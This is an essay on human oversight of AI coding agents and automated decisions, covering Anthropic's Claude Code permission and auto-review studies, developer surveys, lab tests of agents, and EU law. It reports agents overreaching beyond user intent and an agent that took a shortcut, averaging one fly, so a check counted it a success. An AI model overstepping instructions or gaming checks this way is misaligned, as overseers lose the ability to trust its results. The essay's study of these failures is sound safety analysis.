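Using both the check and human review would have stopped 943 commands in this study, only 6 more than the check alone. The check missed 116 commands, and people would have stopped about 17 of those if they had been as good at spotting them as they were at spotting the others. They stopped 6, so the commands that the check missed were probably harder for people to spot too.

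Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits older research, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, in which people paid less attention to security warnings after repeated exposure. Some of the decline may have another cause, because people who click quickly get through more prompts, and Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. Fatigue is only part of the problem, since testers who had just started still missed about 83%.

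Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product that did best, so independent researchers should repeat it. The testers were not working on their own projects. A developer who stood to lose a month's work might read more carefully, and would know which folders mattered. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual. It is hard to say how these effects balance out, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of what developers catch at work. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that the check would probably do better than people who click through prompts all day.

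The comparison also leaves out harmless actions. A check that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands, but it would have been useless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, gives some of the missing figures for an earlier version of the check. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' work. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

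Even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 actions in every 10,000 are dangerous. A check that stops 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones would block about 9 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so about four in five of its alarms would be false. The ratio is worse than in the Patriot example, but a false alarm does far less harm here because Claude usually finds another way to do the job or asks the user. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, contained a block, and cites this as evidence that the check is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

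Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the harm and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. The users were working on real projects this time, but they had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in what they were working on and how careful they were.

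An experiment from outside the company also found that people let bad actions through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), by Salerno and colleagues, tested whether people without a professional software background could protect themselves better by writing rules in plain language beforehand. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The rules people wrote blocked less overreach than approving actions one at a time or leaving the decisions to an automated reviewer. When the agent asked for permission, people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. The commander who sends a drone into a valley can remove most of the risk by shortening the mission, but limits may work less well for an office agent, because its user has to foresee many different kinds of mistake.

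### Reading the code but not the commands

Many developers who carefully review the code their agents write still often approve some of the agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about both kinds of review. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these 105 developers, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

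Approving actions is different from reviewing code. A reviewer can reread code the next day, but an approval concerns something that has not happened yet and often comes in the middle of other work. The approved action may also leave no trace in the code, as when an agent reads a file of passwords. Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show exactly what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without a close look. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, though developers who inspect diffs may just be more careful in general.

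The 61% sounds worse than it is, because it includes developers who often approved only one of seven types of action without close review. For any single type, the share ranged from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for connecting to the internet or outside tools. Approving a familiar, low-risk command at a glance can be sensible, though approving access to passwords that way is harder to defend. Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit, not a mistake.

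Developers who knew of problems with agents tended to review the agents' actions less closely. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the link remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

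Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers may have shifted their attention from approving actions to watching the agent, as Anthropic's usage study implied. When developers explained why they stepped in, 65% mentioned that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% mentioned that it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers may have encountered fewer risky commands, but watching seems mainly to keep the agent on the right task, so the shift is only partly reassuring.

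Supervising agents was also tiring. Although 83% of the developers said that agents had reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of ten supervisory activities very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These figures are all self-reported, by volunteers recruited online. The researchers discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, including five from respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models. Most of the 380 had been answered too fast.

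### Four conditions for oversight

Passi and Singh argue that a person can oversee an agent effectively only under four conditions. *Knowledge* means understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. *Observation* means being able to see and interpret its steps as well as the final result. *Control* means being able to direct the agent, for instance by restricting its tools or forbidding some courses of action. *Intervention* means stepping in to pause, correct or undo the work in time. Intervention depends on the other three, because a user who can pause an agent still has to know when to do so. Builders of the agents that Passi and Singh examined had concentrated on intervention and, to some extent, control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

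Anthropic's testers had the power to intervene, since one click would have stopped the command. They had less knowledge, because the project was not theirs. But Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous, so many testers probably didn't look at them properly, and better information would have helped those testers little. Passi and Singh discuss the burden on people's attention but don't include attention among their four conditions.

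Much of their evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory where a team was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One task used video of fruit flies moving while a small light went on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the flies. Instead it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the team at first counted the run as a success. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

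Neither a permission prompt nor an automated safety check would have prevented this, because reading data and calculating an average are harmless. An action can pass a safety check even when the work is wrong. A scientist could have ruled out the shortcut by specifying every step in advance, but would then have done much of the work that the agent was supposed to save. The laboratory's researchers argued about how much to specify when they designed their tests, because detailed instructions could give the agent the solution.

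Recording everything does not solve the problem of observation either. Passi and Singh describe an experiment in which a team of five agents answered a question about which two American presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking how they reached the answer would have meant reading 7,230 words. For a task about how flies walk, the laboratory's lead researcher had a better method, which was to plot the positions of a fly's left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines did not, he could see at a glance that something had gone wrong. Small errors, such as labels that were all off by one frame of video, could still go unnoticed.

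These examples come from one laboratory's tests of agents, so they can't show how often agents take such shortcuts. They do support Passi and Singh's conclusion that oversight should be spread among several parties. Builders should make it easy to trace a result back to the steps behind it. Employers should give overseers the time, training and authority to act on what they find, and should keep records that outsiders can examine. Otherwise, Passi and Singh warn, users become moral crumple zones. Current practice falls short of this, since only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did.

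### Automatic review by default

On 14 August 2026, automatic review became the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. By late November, it was the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's product documentation, *permission modes*. Customers who have chosen a different default can keep it, and administrators can turn automatic review off.

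In this mode, Claude Code reads files and edits the project without asking. Most other actions, such as running commands, go to the check. By default, the check blocks many actions, including mass deletions in cloud storage and changes to live systems. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user.

By default, the agent used to wait for the user's answer, but now it continues without one unless the check blocks it. This gives the agent more autonomy than level 6, at which a person has a limited time to veto each action. The user is on the loop while watching and out of the loop after leaving the room. Anthropic, which makes both the agent and the check, now mostly decides which actions are too dangerous, although users and administrators can add their own rules.

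The change also means that a high rate of automatic review will be much weaker evidence that users trust it, because many people keep a product's default settings. In February, users had to turn on automatic approval themselves, so Anthropic could plausibly interpret the trend as growing trust.

Permission prompts return if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. As Bainbridge would have predicted, the person then has to judge the cases that the machine could not settle, perhaps after hours of not following the work. But people are more likely to read a prompt carefully if it appears once a week than if it is the fiftieth that afternoon. Anthropic has not published figures on how well people judge these rarer prompts.

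Automatic review may weaken another way people direct the agent, which is by answering its questions. In the February study, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. According to the documentation, the new mode nudges Claude to keep working without such questions unless the user's instructions call for them. A question can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task, which is the problem developers most often step in to correct. Automatic review looks for dangerous actions, so it would not catch a harmless misunderstanding.

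People still choose the goal, and they can ask for a plan and revise it before work begins. They can also set limits as they go. If a user tells Claude not to publish anything before they have reviewed it, the check treats this as a prohibition until the user lifts it. But in a long session the software may condense the conversation and drop that message, and the prohibition with it, so Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a formal rule.

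A few actions still go to a person for approval. If Claude Code recognises that a command would delete the user's home folder, for example, it normally shows a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, it refuses the command. At one level in van Tuijn's framework, naval boats instead go ahead with their own proposal if the human doesn't choose in time. Refusing is the better default for a deletion, because the user can still delete the folder later. The check also blocks Claude by default from merging proposed code changes that no human has approved, so people still review the finished work.

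Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March it conceded that automatic review is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. That person now has to recognise beforehand which jobs call for manual approval and switch back to it. A company that runs an agent has to answer to its customers, whatever the law requires of an overseer. If automatic review lets through a command that wipes their records, they will want an explanation, and the developer who has to provide it may never have seen the command.

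## Laws that require a human overseer

The European Union's AI Act will soon require many organisations to appoint competent people to oversee their software, including employers that use software to rank job applicants. The companies that make this software will have to design it so that these people can oversee it. The Platform Work Directive, an EU law about people who find work through apps, goes further and requires a human to make the decision when a company such as Uber wants to suspend a driver.

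### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act sets the rules on human oversight for *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the fields, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and border management. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that need an outside assessment. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, but EU regulators must take its requirements into account when they write detailed aviation rules.

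The maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official web version of the text, lists five things overseers must be able to do. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this might mean for a recruiter whose software ranks applicants |
|---|---|
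| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | Knowing that it handles career breaks badly |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remembering that a high score can make an ordinary CV look impressive |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interviewing someone whom the software ranked last |
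| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts safely | Pausing automatic rejection emails after a fault |

The overseer needs these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple system may need less oversight than a complex one. Article 14 also does not require a person to approve each decision. For many systems, it would probably be enough to have a person on the loop, such as a recruiter who watches the rankings and can step in.

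A provider can easily supply an override button, but getting people to use it at the right time is much harder. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, the testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. Knowing about automation bias may not help much either, since a recruiter who knows about it can still fail to notice it while reading the fortieth CV of the day.

Article 14 is strictest about *remote biometric identification*, which includes software that compares faces on a camera with a database. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it. Suppose the software produces 100 false matches, and each checker wrongly confirms 20 of them. If the checkers' mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only about 4 of the same matches. But if the same blurred photographs mislead them both, they could jointly confirm as many as 20, the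 same number as one checker working alone.

EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the second checker where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Who appoints the overseer

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the *provider*, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR, explains that providers are responsible for the basic tools of oversight and deployers must assign people to oversee the system. The provider can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review of every rejected applicant.

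The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them.

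This division should make it easier to decide who is responsible for a failure. The provider is at fault if the screen shows a score but gives the recruiter no way to interpret it, and the employer is at fault if it expects the recruiter to check 400 applications before lunch. Together, the two articles cover most of what Passi and Singh considered necessary for overseeing an agent. Neither sets a minimum time for a decision, so an overseer without enough time would have to argue that "support" includes time.

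Some deployers have treated appointing an overseer as paperwork. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that assume an organisational chart is enough. A chart shows who is in charge of the software, but not whether they understand it or can overrule it. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, regards human oversight as a fundamental safeguard but finds that the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, do too little about its quality.

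### Later dates and older systems

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields, such as employment and policing, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. According to the amending regulation, which is on EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of law, the postponement was due to delays in producing technical standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities.

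Under the same regulation, Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation also relaxed a general duty to improve staff's understanding of AI, so organisations do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of knowledge. Overseers of high-risk systems must still have the "necessary competence".

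Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. If a provider sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 14 until it significantly changes the design. Its customers would not have to appoint overseers under Article 26 either. But public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. Few companies leave their software unchanged for years, so the exemption's effect on private companies will depend on which updates regulators count as significant.

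### Decisions about platform workers

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive applies to algorithmic management by companies such as Uber and Deliveroo. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or any other decision that causes equivalent harm. The platform must employ enough people to oversee its automated decisions and give them the authority to override the software. It may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. An overseer who keeps reversing profitable decisions may well need such protection, but Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not provide it.

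If the software flags a driver for taking detours and an employee decides to suspend the account, the platform must give the driver written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. The driver can discuss the facts with a contact person authorized to deal with them, and can request a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the suspension infringed the driver's rights, the platform must reverse it or pay compensation. By comparison, the complaint that led to Uber's Dutch fine took six years to decide.

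The directive does not specify how much thought a human decision requires. The worker who checked Uber drivers' selfies had about 30 seconds for each. At that speed, one employee could approve 120 suspensions an hour, and each would formally be a human decision. A court might find that a platform working this way had not provided "sufficient human resources", but the directive gives no figure for what is sufficient.

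The directive also leaves most decisions about pay to software, because a poorly paid trip is far less harmful to a driver than losing an account. Drivers can still ask for an explanation of automated decisions, and platforms must disclose the main factors in those decisions and how much weight each carries. The drivers whom Binns and colleagues interviewed could find out much less, but they work in Britain, where the directive does not apply.

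A platform must also evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. These evaluations can reveal problems that nobody would notice in a single case. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts if they missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. A supervisor checking one rider's record would have seen missed shifts and a lower priority, which would look reasonable to anyone who didn't ask why the rider was absent.

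### Four countries out of 27

Workers generally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company until their country passes a law to implement it. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the Platform Work Directive's deadline of 2 December 2026. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) adds that unions fear some governments will use the implementation to weaken existing labour laws.

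Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, had urged the federal government to produce one and suggested making food delivery platforms employ their riders directly. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support direct employment because the platforms rely on subcontractors. A rider under contract to a subcontractor may struggle to establish which company must answer for a decision the platform's software made.

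On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to put the directive into law "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in adopting a directive protecting whistle-blowers.

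### Green's objection

A country that passes these laws on time may still get little from them if overseers do their job badly. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of software in government. Twenty-three were laws or proposed laws, and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned two disputed kinds of American software, one that estimates the risk posed by criminal defendants and one that screens families for child welfare workers.

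A law that requires an official to oversee software works only if the official can tell when to overrule it. According to Green, the great majority of studies suggest that people cannot do this reliably. He adds that the policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and that when they do cite evidence, it is mostly to warn that people rely on software too much. Green can still see why governments like human oversight. An official deciding on welfare benefits should treat everyone by the same rules and also respond to each person's circumstances, and these aims conflict. Software is meant to provide the consistency and an official who can overrule it the flexibility, so requiring both looks like a sensible compromise.

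His other objection is that a human overseer can make bad software acceptable. A government might hesitate to let an error-prone program decide who gets benefits, but buy it if an official signs off on each decision. If the official then misses the errors, the law meant to protect the public has made them no safer, and it could create a moral crumple zone by letting the agency and its supplier blame the official.

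Green proposes that a government agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm for a particular kind of decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, with or without an overseer. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it must provide evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency must then publish its case, and may use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Green opposes both banning the software altogether and letting it decide alone.

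A flawed algorithm may still be better than the method it would replace. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than public servants. While an agency spends two years gathering proof that an algorithm works, it keeps using its old method without having to prove that the old method works. This is a reason to hold both methods to the same test, and to require less evidence where a mistake is easy to reverse.

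The AI Act is also less open to Green's criticism than some of the policies he surveyed. Article 14 is one of several requirements for high-risk systems and is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the others. A provider cannot excuse inaccurate software by saying that a person supervises it. But the Act does not generally require the public approval that Green wants, and an overseer who catches few errors may still reassure a buyer.

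### What an appeal adds

Defenders of human oversight can reply that removing the human, even one who misses most errors, also removes a route of appeal. A driver who has lost an account needs someone who will listen, can understand an unusual excuse and has the power to restore the account.

This is a good argument for human review after a complaint, but a weaker one for human approval of every decision. Green defines oversight as a person's judgement when the algorithm produces a result. At that point, the overseer usually has no more information than the software had. Someone who reviews a complaint also hears from the person affected, who may be able to prove that a road closure caused a supposed detour. That evidence gives the reviewer a chance, which the first overseer did not have, to correct the software.

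Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas that provides some evidence for the value of review. Nearly a third of respondents said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures are self-reported, and workers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But if the figures are even roughly right, many of the deactivations were wrong and someone was able to correct them.

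Appeals cannot replace other checks, because many people never appeal. A job applicant rejected by a program may not know that it made a mistake, and may have found another job by the time anyone replies. Under the Platform Work Directive, the platform also reviews its own decision first, so a worker may have to persuade the same company that made it. The directive gives workers a right to impartial dispute resolution after that review, and lets courts order a platform to disclose evidence.

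### Measuring whether oversight helps

Job centres in Poland have used software to sort unemployed people into groups, with officials able to change the result. Like the approval rates of people who use coding agents, the number of results that officials change is a poor guide to how well they oversee the software. An official who changes a lot may even be making things worse. The share of decisions that are wrong after human review is:

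errors after review = e·(1 − c) + (1 − e)·w

Here e is the share of results that the software gets wrong, c is the share of those errors that the official corrects, and w is the share of correct results that the official wrongly changes. Suppose the software sorts 1,000 people and puts 100 in the wrong group. The official corrects 30 of these errors but also changes 45 of the 900 correct results. These 75 changes raise the number of errors from 100 to 115, even though they make the official look conscientious.

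The same official would be useful with worse software. If the software got 300 of the 1,000 wrong, the official would correct 90 errors and introduce 35, leaving 245. Because an overseer who reduces errors in a poor system can add them to a good one, an agency that upgrades its software has to test the oversight again. The formula also counts all errors equally. Wrongly denying someone help may be much worse than wrongly offering it, so an official who causes a few extra errors of the milder kind could still be worth having.

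In hiring, software can influence the person who is supposed to correct it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, cites research that found that biased recommendations from language models alter people's hiring decisions. If recruiters absorb the software's bias, having them approve each decision will not remove it.

Even a recruiter who resists the software's influence may be unable to see the bias. Suppose a program shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 equally qualified women. Most of the rejected women would also have been rejected under fair treatment, so each rejection may look defensible when the recruiter reads one CV at a time. The gap appears only when someone adds up the results. A provider could show those totals on the overseer's screen, which would fit Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to detect anomalies.

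Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors. A provider might supply a clear manual, an explanation of each score and an override button, and consider that enough. A regulator could demand more, since the article requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and the Commission still has to issue guidelines on how to apply it. A useful test would mix applications with known errors into a recruiter's normal work, then count how many errors the recruiter corrects and how many correct results they wrongly change. The test would be repeated some months later, when the novelty has worn off. A small employer would struggle to run it, but a provider with hundreds of customers could do so for all of them.
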